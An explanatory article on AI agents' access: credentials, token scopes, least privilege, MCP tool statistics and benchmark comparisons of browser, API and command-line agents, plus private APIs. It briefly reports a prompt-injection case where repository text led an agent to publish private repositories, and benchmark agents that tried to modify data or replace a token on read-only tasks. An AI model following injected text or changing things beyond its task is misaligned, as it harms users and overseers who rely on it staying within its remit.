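# Access levels for AI agents: public interfaces, private APIs, credentials and system permissions

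## What an agent's access consists of

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. A tool is a function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a calendar, a company's database or a bank account. The model on its own produces only text, so the agent does everything else through other software, and its access limits what it can read or change there.

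An agent's access consists of an interface and authority. The interface is the channel through which the agent reaches software: a web page, a programming interface, a command line, or control of the screen and mouse. Authority is what the agent is allowed to do there. The two can vary independently. An agent on a given web page may be a visitor or the site's administrator, and an agent with administrator's rights may use them by clicking through menus or by sending requests from a program. The interface affects how often an agent finishes its task and how quickly. Authority limits the harm the agent can do if the model makes a mistake or someone tricks it.

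### How an agent carries out one action

Suppose a user asks an agent how many issues (reported bugs and requests) are open in a project on GitHub, the website where developers store and share code. The software around the model first gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally states what arguments the tool takes. The model reads the question and the list, then writes a short structured text containing the name of the tool that lists issues and the project's name as its argument.

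That text has no effect by itself. A conventional program turns it into a request and sends it to GitHub's API (application programming interface, a set of requests that one program can send to another). The program also sends a credential, which is anything that proves to a service that it should accept a request, such as a password, an API key, a token, or the session cookie that a browser keeps after its user logs in. GitHub looks up whose credential it is, checks whether the holder may read that project's issues, and returns either the list or an error. The program passes the response to the model, which counts the entries or calls another tool.

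Many agents now discover and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the program on the agent's side that calls them. In the current version of the standard, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client sends one message to request the list of tools and another to call a tool, with the tool's name and arguments. If the model supplies a bad argument, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation that the model can use to try again. In July, the project behind the standard reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

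A model can act using a credential that never appears in the text it reads or writes. Authorisation is optional under Model Context Protocol (2025), but when a client follows the protocol's authorisation rules, it adds an access token to the header of every web request it sends, even when several requests belong to one session. A server that runs on the user's own machine instead takes its credentials from the environment, the settings that a computer passes to the programs it starts.

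Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, see this separation as the main difference from older software. When a person clicks a button on a website, the site normally checks that same person's login. With an agent, the user who asked for the task, the model that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four different parties. The paper therefore distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which decides whether that party may take a particular action. A valid token is enough for authentication but does not show that the action is authorised.

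### Permissions, scopes and effective authority

A permission is an authorised operation on a particular resource. Reading project A's issues, changing project A's code and reading project B's issues are three separate permissions. A token's scope limits which operations and resources the token covers. When a user issues a token for an agent, the token normally grants only those of the user's own permissions that fall within its scope. For example, a token with write scope does not let the agent write to a project that the user can only read.

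The tool can narrow access further. An agent whose only tool lists issues cannot delete a project, even if the token behind the tool would permit it. But this protection works only if the agent cannot get the token another way. If the agent also has a command line on the computer where the token is stored in a file, it can read the file and send any request the token permits.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as the set of all pairs of an operation and a resource where the agent can currently cause its deployment to perform that operation on that resource, regardless of what anyone intended. The agent may do this directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. To determine this set, one would list what the service permits the holder of each reachable credential to do, keep only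 what the agent's tools can express, and combine the results.

This is hard in practice. Parkinson and colleagues propose a central component that issues and tracks all of an agent's credentials, but they concede that it can measure only the authority it has issued. It does not count credentials already inside tools or tokens that a tool server retains.

A list of tools does not establish an agent's effective authority. The Model Context Protocol allows a server to show a caller only the tools that fit the caller's scopes, but still requires the server to enforce access controls. A tool labelled read-only may also do more than read. The protocol tells clients to distrust such annotations, which describe how a tool behaves, unless they come from a server the client already trusts.

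An agent gets its permissions in one of two ways. In delegated access, the agent acts on behalf of a user and within that user's permissions. Alternatively, an organisation gives the agent its own identity and permissions, much as it would open an account for a new employee. Delegation is convenient because the accounts already exist, but by default it lets the agent do everything the user may do, and few tasks need that much access.

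### Six levels of access

An agent has the least access to an online service when it browses anonymously, opening public pages without a credential. In a logged-in browser, the agent works in a session that a user has opened, and the site treats the agent's clicks as the user's own.

A public API is a documented programming interface that a service offers to outside developers. The agent sends requests with a token that a user has issued, and the service can limit that token to certain operations. A private API is meant only for the service's own software or chosen partners, and is often undocumented. Many web pages fetch their contents through private APIs, so an agent that can observe a page's traffic may be able to send the same requests.

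An administrator key gives an agent authority over settings and other people's data. The highest grade of administrator key, superadmin, covers an organisation's whole account. The last level is control of the operating system, the software that manages a computer's files, programs and network connections. An agent at this level can run commands unless it is restricted by a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach.

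These levels are naturally listed roughly from the outside of a service inwards. The order is a poor measure of power, because each level covers a wide range of authority and the ranges overlap.

| Level | Usual credential | A small amount of authority | A large amount of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous browsing | None | Reading public pages | Submitting forms open to anyone |
| Logged-in browser | Session cookie | Seeing one customer's orders | Using an administrator's control panel |
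| Public API | User's token | Reading one project | Nearly everything the user can do |
| Private API | Cookie or token of the service's own app | Fetching the data behind one page | Operations that the public API leaves out |
| Administrator key | Key with administrator's rights | Changing one project's settings | Managing every account in an organisation |
| Operating system | Login to an account on the computer | Editing one folder in a sandbox | Using all files, programs and saved credentials |

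An agent using a browser where an administrator has logged in can delete accounts and change who can see what, while an agent with a read-only API token can do neither. GitHub's project roles, from least to most authority, are Read, Triage, Write, Maintain and Admin. A person with the Admin role has it on both the website and the API.

Even ranking agents by authority alone would be misleading. Authority is a set of permissions, and one set is clearly larger than another only if it includes everything in the other. A token that can read a company's payroll and a token that can edit its public help pages each grant a permission the other lacks. Which is more dangerous depends on whether the owner fears disclosure or vandalism more.

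NIST, the US standards agency, took a similar view after a workshop with about 140 experts. Its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* sorts agents both by whether their tools can only read, can write within constraints, or can write freely, and by whether they work in trusted or untrusted surroundings. A coding agent in a trusted code repository can write freely there. A browsing agent can write only within constraints but reads pages that anyone may have written. Neither ranks above the other overall. Surroundings matter because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads content with hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user.

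### One task at four levels

Counting one software project's open issues is about as small a task as an agent can have, so it is easy to see which access the task doesn't need at each level. Suppose the project is public and the user also works on several private projects for an employer.

With anonymous browsing, the agent opens the project's page and reads the number beside the list of issues. It can also read anything else GitHub shows to the public, and the rest of the open web if nothing confines its browser. It cannot change the project, so the worst mistake it can make on GitHub is to report a wrong number. However, it would fail if the project were private.

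In the user's logged-in browser, the agent opens the same page and reads the same number, so the extra access doesn't help it count the issues. But it could also close those issues, post comments under the user's name, open the employer's private code, and edit any code the user can edit. If the user administers a project, the agent can go to the settings page and start deleting the project, though the site may ask for the password again first.

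Two tokens for the same public API can grant very different access. Parkinson and colleagues use almost the same task as their running example, an assistant that summarises the open issues of one project through GitHub's MCP server. The task requires two read-only tools on that project. If the user supplies an older "classic" GitHub token with the scope for repositories (GitHub's term for stored projects), the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. With a newer, fine-grained token, the user can restrict the agent to reading that single repository, so the only unneeded access left is to the repository's other contents.

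Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of an attack in which malicious text in a public repository led an agent to read and publish its user's private repositories. They note that the narrow token would have prevented this without any change to the model or the tools.

At the fourth level, the agent controls the user's computer. It runs a command that fetches the list of issues and counts the lines. It can also read and delete the user's files, install programs, send data to any network address, and use credentials it finds on the machine, including the browser's cookies, tokens saved by other programs and keys to the employer's servers. The agent therefore has most of the access that the logged-in browser and the broad token offered, plus access to services unrelated to GitHub. In a sandbox with one empty folder, no saved credentials and a connection only to GitHub, the same agent has little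 more access than the anonymous visitor had.

All four agents return the same number, so a user who judges them only by the result cannot tell that one of them could have deleted everything on a hard disk while producing it.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege rules out such surpluses. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, is its usual source and lists it among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

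Saltzer had already stated the principle in *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, drafted in 1973 and published in 1974. He wrote it for a system that many people shared at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His wording covered every program but only "privileged" users. The 1975 paper dropped the word "privileged", which extended the principle to all users.

Saltzer and Schroeder's reasons for least privilege apply to AI agents with little change. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, which makes improper uses of a privilege less likely. If somebody does misuse a privilege, there are fewer programs to examine. Their example was the military "need-to-know" rule, under which people see only the information their duties require. They also used an airline's booking system to show why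 people who share a computer should not all have the same authority. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The airline has grounds to restrict printing even though it changes nothing in the database, because a read-only credential can still do harm.

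In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to start from no access and add permissions, rather than start from full access and take some away. If a designer fails to grant a permission someone needs, that person cannot do their job and complains, but if a designer fails to remove an unneeded permission, nobody notices in normal use. This helps explain why excess permissions persist, including on agents. They seem to be very common in the automation that came before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the scripts that run routine jobs on a project, held more privilege than they needed.

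An agent's job keeps changing, unlike that of a conventional program. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so an administrator can work out its permissions once. The coding assistant that summarises issues in the morning may have to repair a failing build in the afternoon, which requires writing code, and the next request may concern another repository. Any fixed set of permissions wide enough for all three tasks is wider than any one of them needs. Saltzer and Schroeder called changes of authorisation during use a severe complication, and for a general-purpose agent such changes are normal.

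### The tools that agents have

Credentials are secret, so an outsider cannot survey how much authority people give their agents, but tools are often public. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected MCP servers from GitHub and the MCP server registry Smithery. After removing duplicates and unrelated code, Stein had 19,388 servers offering a total of 177,436 tools.

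Stein then had a language model classify the tools by direct impact and by generality. The impact categories, which come from NIST, are perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) and action (changing something outside the agent). Narrow tools work in one constrained environment, while general tools open an unconstrained one. A tool that searches Ticketmaster for tickets is a narrow perception tool, and one that searches the whole internet is a general perception tool. A tool that sends cryptocurrency through Coinbase is a narrow action tool, and one that operates a computer by mouse clicks is a general action tool. General action tools widen an agent's range the most. Human experts who labelled samples agreed with the model on 81% of the impact labels and 72% of the generality labels, so the impact labels are more reliable.

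Half of the published tools only let an agent perceive, and 36% let it act. But action tools accounted for 65% of use in February 2026, up from 27% in November 2024. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71% over the same period.

Stein measures use by downloads, and could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. A download records that somebody installed a server, not that an agent called it, and Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Someone who installs a server with ten reading tools and ten writing tools, but only reads, therefore adds equally to the reading and writing counts. The figures also leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software and other IT tools account for about 90% of the downloads, so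 much of the action is probably file editing. The rise is too large for these flaws to be likely to explain all of it, but it is a rise in what people equip agents to do. The share of agents' actual steps that change something could be well below 65%.

The study also measures which interfaces an agent has, not what the agent is authorized to do with them. It counts a tool for sending email as an action tool whether or not the credential behind it permits sending. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies the login, or through a tool that runs code if the user supplies API tokens. The last two tools can't reach the files without those credentials.

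General-purpose tools, which are the hardest to confine, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of the downloads of general-purpose servers, 94% were of servers that could act, mostly by driving a browser or running arbitrary code. Among read-only tools, 95% of downloads were of narrow tools, which typically fetch data through an API. Developers have thus tended to restrict how agents look things up more than how they make changes.

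## What agents achieve through web pages, APIs and a command line

Researchers compare interfaces by giving the same model the same tasks through each one. In experiments up to early 2026, agents that composed their own API requests mostly matched or beat agents that clicked through web pages, and usually cost less. Agents with a fixed list of tools did well only where the list covered the task. Results from late 2026 suggest that the strongest models now do about as well through a screen as through an API.

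### How an agent uses each interface

When an agent works through a web page, the program around the model sends it either a screenshot or the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields that browsers also provide to screen readers for blind people. The model replies with an action, such as clicking an element or typing text into a field. The program carries out the action and sends back the new page. A task may take dozens of these steps, and the model has to read a page at each one.

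When an agent uses fixed tools, someone has decided in advance which operations it can request. An MCP server for a help desk might offer one tool to create an incident report and another to list existing ones. Calls are short and usually valid, but the agent cannot perform an operation that no tool covers.

An agent with free access to an API composes each request itself, including the address, the method (such as GET to read or POST to create) and any data. It may do this in a short program or with curl, a command that sends web requests. A command line also lets the agent save a long response to a file, filter it, or repeat a request for a hundred records. But the agent has to know or discover which addresses exist and what data they accept, so its first attempts often fail.

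*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents attempting the same task, ordering an iPad Pro through ServiceNow, software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. The agent with fixed tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The browser agent reached the catalogue page but mishandled a page embedded in it, and failed after many costly steps. The command-line agent first sent incorrectly quoted data and tried addresses that did not exist. It then wrote the data to a temporary file, found the right address and placed the order, at about a tenth of the browser agent's cost.

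### Success on the same tasks

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of web browsing and API calls by agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It tested them on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a map service, a forum like Reddit, and GitLab, a site for storing code. An agent that browsed completed 14.8% of the tasks, one that called the sites' APIs completed 29.2%, and one that could do both completed 38.9%.

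In one task, agents had to count the commits (saved changes to the code) that a certain user had made to a project. The browsing agent logged in, opened the list of commits and scrolled, but saw only other people's commits. After 15 steps it reached its limit and answered zero. The API agent used three lines of code to fetch the list and count that user's commits.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they probably overstated the advantage of APIs even in 2024. The browsing agent was a simple baseline. A more elaborate browsing agent, AWM, which reuses routines from earlier tasks, had already scored 35.5% on the same benchmark, more than the API-only agent.

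A later experiment found a smaller difference. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2026), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers. Each shop offered its products through web pages, through MCP tools of its own design, and through NLWeb, a standard for answering ordinary-language questions with results in a common format. A fourth kind of agent searched an index built in advance from the shops' pages. With OpenAI's GPT-5, the web-page agent completed 69% of the tasks, the MCP and NLWeb agents 73% each, and the index agent 79%. The paper reports 91 tasks, but the counts for its four categories add up to 83. On 83 tasks, the four-point difference between web pages and MCP is about three tasks, which could be chance.

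The gap was widest for purchases. The web-page agent completed 67% of these because it had trouble with navigation and forms, while the other three completed 93%, a difference of four tasks out of only 15. An agent cannot buy anything from an index, so the index agent placed its orders through functions that the researchers had written for it. Its purchase score therefore reflects the use of fixed tools rather than the index.

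The web-page agent was competitive in the harder searches. With GPT-5, it completed 75% of the tasks that involved finding the cheapest suitable product, compared with 65% to 72% for the other agents. For vague requests, such as compact keyboards suited to remote work, it completed 60%, below the index agent's 74% but above NLWeb's 53% and MCP's 47%. The index agent had an advantage on these requests because one query searched all four shops. The MCP and NLWeb agents typically made four to six queries per task and needed four to search each shop once, which left little room to refine a search.

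Bechard and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, with 729 tasks and four models. Of the tasks, 330 were on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab and 207 on ERPNext, which companies use for accounts, stock and staff records. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task.

| Model | Fixed tools over MCP | Browser | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
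| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly better with the command line than with the browser. For the other three models, the scores were too close to tell which was better. All four models scored higher with the command line on ServiceNow and with the browser on GitLab, so a benchmark with more GitLab tasks would have favoured the browser.

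All the authors work for ServiceNow, which supplies nearly half the tasks, and this is a reason to treat the comparison with caution. But fixed tools came last on all three platforms, so that finding doesn't depend on the company's own product.

Two smaller models with public weights, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B, did much better at the command line (46% and 55%) than in the browser (25% and 35%). Weaker models seem to be at the greatest disadvantage in the browser. Gemma scored 44 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro there, 31 points lower at the command line and 14 points lower with fixed tools.

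None of these agents was dependable, even with a good success rate. The ServiceNow tasks consist of 33 types with ten variants each. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79% of the tasks at the command line, but it completed all ten variants of only 41% of the types. In the browser, it completed all ten variants of 48% of the types. These lower figures would matter more to a company that wants to automate one recurring job.

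### Why seven general tools beat 83 narrow ones

The number of tools an agent has is a poor predictor of how many tasks it can complete. Bechard and colleagues' fixed-tool agent had 83 tools on ServiceNow and completed 12% to 19% of the tasks, depending on the model. On ERPNext, it had seven tools and completed 56% to 69%.

The ERPNext tools can read, create or update records of any type, look up which types and fields exist, run reports and log in. Most of the 83 ServiceNow tools perform one operation on one kind of record. The set includes 15 tools for planning software projects and 12 for managing workflows, but none for ordering from the catalogue, reading a chart on a dashboard or registering a piece of hardware. Such gaps made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible for this agent.

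Missing tools were only part of the problem. On the 444 tasks that all three agents could in principle do, the fixed-tool agent completed 52% to 60%, while the command-line agent completed 73% to 79%. The existing tools were often too rigid. For example, a tool for creating an incident report may accept a handful of fields when the API behind it accepts dozens, and the agent cannot set the fields that the tool leaves out.

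Bechard and colleagues then tested whether agents needed the command line to achieve these results. They gave the two Claude models a single tool that sends any request to the platform's API, with no files and no command line. Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.5% of all tasks at $0.15 per task, and Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% at $0.25. This matched the command line's success rate at about a quarter of the cost. Limited access to the API, rather than MCP, had held back the fixed-tool agents. An MCP server could offer the same general tool, although a tool that can send any request could also do more harm.

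Most of these tasks needed only a few requests, so the command line might still be worth using on larger jobs. With the single tool, the model has to make a separate call for every record it changes and read every response in full, while a script can update a hundred records in one step.

Song and colleagues had already found that API agents do better when the API covers more of what their tasks require. GitLab's API has 988 endpoints (addresses that each perform one operation), and the API agent completed 43.9% of the GitLab tasks, while the browsing agent completed 12.8%. The Reddit clone had only 18 endpoints, and the API agent completed 9.4% of its tasks. After the researchers added 13 endpoints, including one for voting on posts, success rose to 18.9%. The map service had only 53 endpoints, but they covered most of what its tasks required, and the agent completed 45.4%. In a sample of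 100 tasks from the whole benchmark, half were impossible through the APIs alone, and the agent completed 33 of the other 50.

Adding narrow tools to fill every gap can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, because the model must read all their descriptions. For *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) assembled 158 tools for desktop programs such as spreadsheets and code editors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of tasks when it saw only the tools for the program in use, and 15.5% when it saw all 158.

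### Cost and time

Model providers charge by the text token, which is a fragment of text and is unrelated to the access tokens used as credentials. Agents use many text tokens when they work through web pages. In Steiner and colleagues' shops, the web-page agent averaged 367 seconds and about 235,000 text tokens per task across GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. The MCP agent averaged 87 seconds and 112,000 tokens, the NLWeb agent 81 seconds and 78,000, and the index agent 83 seconds and 58,000.

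Bechard and colleagues found the largest cost difference with Claude Opus 4.6 on ERPNext, where a task cost $6.49 in the browser and $0.72 at the command line. The agent was somewhat more accurate in the browser, at 81.6% against 76.8%, so a user might still choose the browser when mistakes have serious consequences.

Per completed task, the command line cost about half as much as fixed tools or less with three of the four models, and about the same with Opus 4.6. Fixed tools look cheap in the table above because its costs include failed tasks.

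The order was reversed in 2024, when Song and colleagues' browsing agent cost about $0.10 per task and their API agent $1.20. The API agent cost more mainly because its instructions had to describe the available endpoints, nearly a thousand for GitLab. Newer models seem to know the common APIs already. Bechard and colleagues gave their agents no documentation in the main comparison, and when they added it for the command-line agents, the overall success rate changed by less than a percentage point. On ServiceNow, Sonnet 4.6 did worse with documentation because it spent many of its steps reading pages written for human users.

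Letting the agent keep notes helped more. When Sonnet 4.6 had a folder where it could record what had worked on earlier tasks, its success rate at the command line rose from 72.7% to 76.1%, and its average cost on ServiceNow fell by 44%.

### Programs instead of single clicks

Some of the advantage of APIs comes from the agent writing programs, and programs can also operate a web page. *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, describes a Microsoft system of the same name that gives the model only a command line. The agent writes scripts that open a browser, find elements on the page and fill in a whole form at once. It takes screenshots when it needs to see the page.

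On Odysseys, a benchmark of 200 long tasks that span several websites, GPT-5.4 completed 60.1% of the tasks with Webwright and 33.5% without it. Webwright also makes the agent check its work before finishing, so scripting may not account for the whole gain. Lu and colleagues still expect agents to need ordinary clicks and typing where a site is unfamiliar, unstable or closed to scripts.

Programs help most when a task involves many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared phone agents that tap the screen with agents that use only a command line, on 45 tasks chosen to suit the command line. The command-line agents led by 27% to 47% and averaged 10.7 steps, compared with 18.6 for the screen-tapping agents. The gap was largest, about 52 points, on tasks that required totals or rankings, because a command can add up or sort a whole table while an agent at the screen must scroll through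 it. Given the choice of tasks, the results don't show how well command-line agents would handle typical phone use.

### What only the browser could do

An administrator in ServiceNow can impersonate another user, which means working in the system as that person. Browser agents completed 95% of the benchmark's ten impersonation tasks, averaged over the four models, and command-line agents completed none. The command-line agent found what looked like the right address and received a success response, but nothing changed, because ServiceNow keeps track of the impersonation in the browser's cookies. An agent could in principle capture those cookies and send them with its later requests, but none of the agents worked this out.

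ServiceNow's visual workflow editor is a firmer limit on agents that use public APIs. A user can drag steps together to build a workflow that looks up urgent incidents every morning and emails a list to a colleague. Bechard and colleagues report that the public APIs offer no way to build one, so a browser is the only dependable method unless an agent uses the undocumented requests behind the page. Their benchmark contains no such tasks, so the command-line agent avoids some failures.

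In other cases the browser was more direct. GitLab users can star a project or follow a person with one click, while an API agent must first look up the identifiers. Browser agents completed 81% of GitLab's social tasks and command-line agents 71%. Browser agents also did better on questions that require counting commits, although Song and colleagues' browsing agent had failed on this kind of task. GitLab displays some of these totals, so the browser agent could read a number that the command-line agent had to work out from the project's history.

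### Agents with two interfaces

An agent with both a browser and an API can choose the better one for each step. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the hybrid agent used both in 78% of tasks. One task was to delete all the negative reviews of a product. No API endpoint could delete them, and finding the product by clicking took too many steps, so the agent got the product's address through the API and then deleted the reviews in the browser.

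An agent with two interfaces can also choose the worse one for a task. When asked for the email address of the person with the most commits to a project, the same hybrid agent used only the browser and ran out of steps. The API-only agent found the answer with one request.

How well an agent chooses between the browser and the command line seems to depend on the model. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, the hybrid version of Opus 4.6 completed 81.4% of tasks, a little more than with either interface alone, at $2.22 per task. The hybrid version of Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.0%, no more than with either interface alone, and cost more than three times as much as the command line. On ServiceNow, it made 82% of its calls through the browser, despite instructions to prefer the command line for handling records. It took 30 to 50 browser actions to filter a list when a few API requests would have been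 enough.

Bechard and colleagues calculate that Sonnet 4.6 would have reached 89% on the ServiceNow tasks, up from about 73%, if it had always used the better of the two interfaces for each task. This probably overstates what a hybrid could gain, because two attempts through the same interface would also fail on somewhat different tasks.

Agents that control a whole desktop also benefit from a second interface. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) notes that most published results on OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, come from agents that work only with screenshots, mouse and keyboard. When Jia and colleagues added their tools to OSWorld, the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet from 40.1% to 43.3% with a limit of 50. The models that gained most had been poor at controlling the screen. Some of the tools began as solutions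 to OSWorld tasks, so they may suit this benchmark unusually well, even though human reviewers removed those that fitted only one task.

Despite its name, the "tool invocation rate" in Jia and colleagues' study is the share of tasks that an agent completed while also making the right choice about whether to use tools. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest rate, 36.3%, and completed 43.3% of tasks, so it made the right choice in about five out of six of the tasks it completed. Most of the shortfall came from tasks it failed to complete, so the low rate is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that models use tools too little.

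Training a model to use both screen control and a command line may matter more than giving it access to both. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), adding a command line to screen control helped most models complete only three to eight more tasks. A small model that the researchers had trained to combine the two completed 41 more, raising its success rate from 23.4% to 40.2%. When a model could complete a task either way, the command line took fewer steps.

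The model in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) also uses both commands and the screen. In one demonstration, it processed data with commands and then checked the result on the screen. It fully completed 13.9% of the long workflows in OSWorld's second version, which was competitive with the leading closed models. Long desktop tasks thus remained hard in mid-2026, even with both interfaces.

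### Whether stronger models close the gap

The models in the largest comparisons date from early 2026 or before, and screen control has improved since. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared screens and APIs using recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash on four tasks, such as finding the way through a simulated building and marking moving objects in a video. The program built for each task offered the same operations as on-screen controls and as text commands. The scores differed by no more than four points on any task, and the screen scored higher on two.

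This test was easy for agents using the screen, because the researchers had designed the programs for agents and each interface offered everything the other did. Real websites are messier, but Aggarwal and Welleck also cite a 2026 evaluation by NeoCognition in which the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs.

*RecreationWorld* (2026) tested four models that could use both a screen and a command line. The highest scorer, GPT-6 Astra, made 73% of its calls through the screen, the largest share of the four, mostly to look rather than to click. That share overstates how much of the work happened on screen, because the study counts a command that performs many operations as one call. Four models are also too few to show that using the screen more leads to better results.

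How operations are presented to a model can affect its performance, even when the operations themselves are the same. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) presented identical operations either as MCP tools or as typed commands and ran both through the same program. The commands came from a fixed list, so they gave the agents no more freedom than the tools did. The small model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on simulated household tasks, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands on simulated shopping. The size and direction of the effect also varied across the other five models.

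Some failures happened because the model chose a sensible action but expressed it in the wrong format. Shi and colleagues made the model choose the action first, and let it correct only the wording if the call failed. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in all six settings they tried, by up to nine points. Developers therefore have to test which format works best for their particular model and task.

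### The accounts behind the interfaces

None of these experiments tested whether an agent with fewer permissions would do worse. Song and colleagues put an access token in the API agent's instructions, where the model could read it. They gave the hybrid agent both the token and a logged-in web page, so its second interface came with a second credential. The API for the shop's administration tasks required an administrator's token. Steiner and colleagues describe no accounts or permissions.

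In Bechard and colleagues' experiment, every agent started already logged in. They do not name the account's role on ServiceNow, but the browser agents could impersonate other users, so the account must have had at least some administrator powers. The fixed-tool agent therefore apparently had a powerful account despite its limited set of tools.

One of the agent's 83 tools creates a script that runs on ServiceNow's own server with the account's privileges. On 12 tasks, the agent wrote such a script to get data that no other tool could reach. The narrow tools had limited its success on ServiceNow to less than a quarter of the command line's, but they did not reliably confine what it could do. The scripts would also be harder to audit than ordinary API requests.

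The scoring could not detect unwanted side effects, because it checked only that the requested result existed. Bechard and colleagues therefore searched the records of what the agents had sent. On tasks that asked only for information, the command-line agent tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs, and the fixed-tool agent in 2 of 466. When one task asked for the token for a news feed, three of the four models tried to replace the token with a new one. A read-only credential would have blocked this. Bechard and colleagues recommend such credentials for agents that only look things up, but did not test any agent with one.

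## Private and undocumented APIs, and who may use them

The API agents in these experiments mostly sent requests to endpoints that a service had published for outside developers. A website's own pages usually also call endpoints that the public documentation omits. An agent that calls these directly can be much faster than one that clicks through the pages, and can sometimes do things the public API does not offer. But the endpoints may change without warning, some checks may run only in the page, and the company that runs the site may not want outside agents there at all.

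### How a web page gets its data

When a shopper opens a product page, the shop's server often sends little more than a layout and a program. The program runs in the browser and requests the price, stock level and reviews from the server. The server returns structured data, made up of labelled values, which the program arranges on the screen. The browser attaches the shopper's session cookie to these requests so that the server can return that shopper's basket or address.

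The shopper can watch all of this in the developer panel of any major browser, which lists every request and response. An agent that controls a browser can record the same list. If the agent sees that a price came from an address ending in the product's number, it can substitute another product's number and get that product's price without opening a page.

These endpoints form the site's private API. They can cover functions that the public API lacks, as with ServiceNow's visual workflow editor.

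### How much faster a direct call is

*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that collects private endpoints and shares them among agents. While an agent browses, Unbrowse records the traffic and discards advertising, analytics and images. For each remaining endpoint, it works out what a request must contain, what the server returns and what kind of login the server expects. It then publishes this description in a shared index. Each user's credentials stay encrypted on that user's machine, and that user's agent sends its requests from there.

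When an agent asks for something, Unbrowse looks for a known endpoint on the machine, then in the shared index, and opens a browser only if it finds none. At the time of the study, the index held about 10,000 endpoints on more than 500 domains.

The researchers timed Unbrowse against a browser on 94 of these domains. Every task was to look something up, such as the number of stars on a GitHub project or the weather in a city. Direct calls took 950 milliseconds on average and the browser took 3,404, with medians of 630 and 3,402. On 18 sites, a direct call took less than 100 milliseconds.

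An ordinary script controlled the browser in this test, loading each page and extracting values from places the researchers had specified. No language model read the page. The difference is therefore mostly the time a browser needs to load and run a page. It would be larger for a real browsing agent, which also has to interpret the page.

Other features of the test favoured Unbrowse. All 94 domains came from its own index, and the researchers timed the third attempt, after two warm-up rounds, on a single laptop in Singapore. They measured speed on tasks that both methods could do, so the results don't show which method succeeds more often, and they don't cover buying, posting or deleting. The researchers also built the system they tested, and Tham works for the company behind it, which charges for searches of the index.

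Unbrowse is slower than a browser on sites that are not yet in its index. In a trial on 20 new domains, discovering the endpoints and answering the first request took 12.4 seconds on average, with a median of 8.2 seconds. Tham and colleagues estimate that an agent, or several agents sharing the index, must reuse a popular endpoint three to five times to recover the lost time. Direct calls therefore suit tasks that many people repeat, such as checking prices, better than a one-off task on an obscure site.

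Unbrowse found no usable endpoint on two of the 20 domains. The sample is small, but this result counts against the paper's premise that every modern website has such an API behind its pages.

### What an agent gives up

A company has a reason to keep a published API stable, because customers' programs depend on it. It has no such reason with a private endpoint, because it can change the endpoint and its own page on the same day without visitors noticing. The change may break an agent that calls the endpoint directly, and the agent's user can't turn to the company for support.

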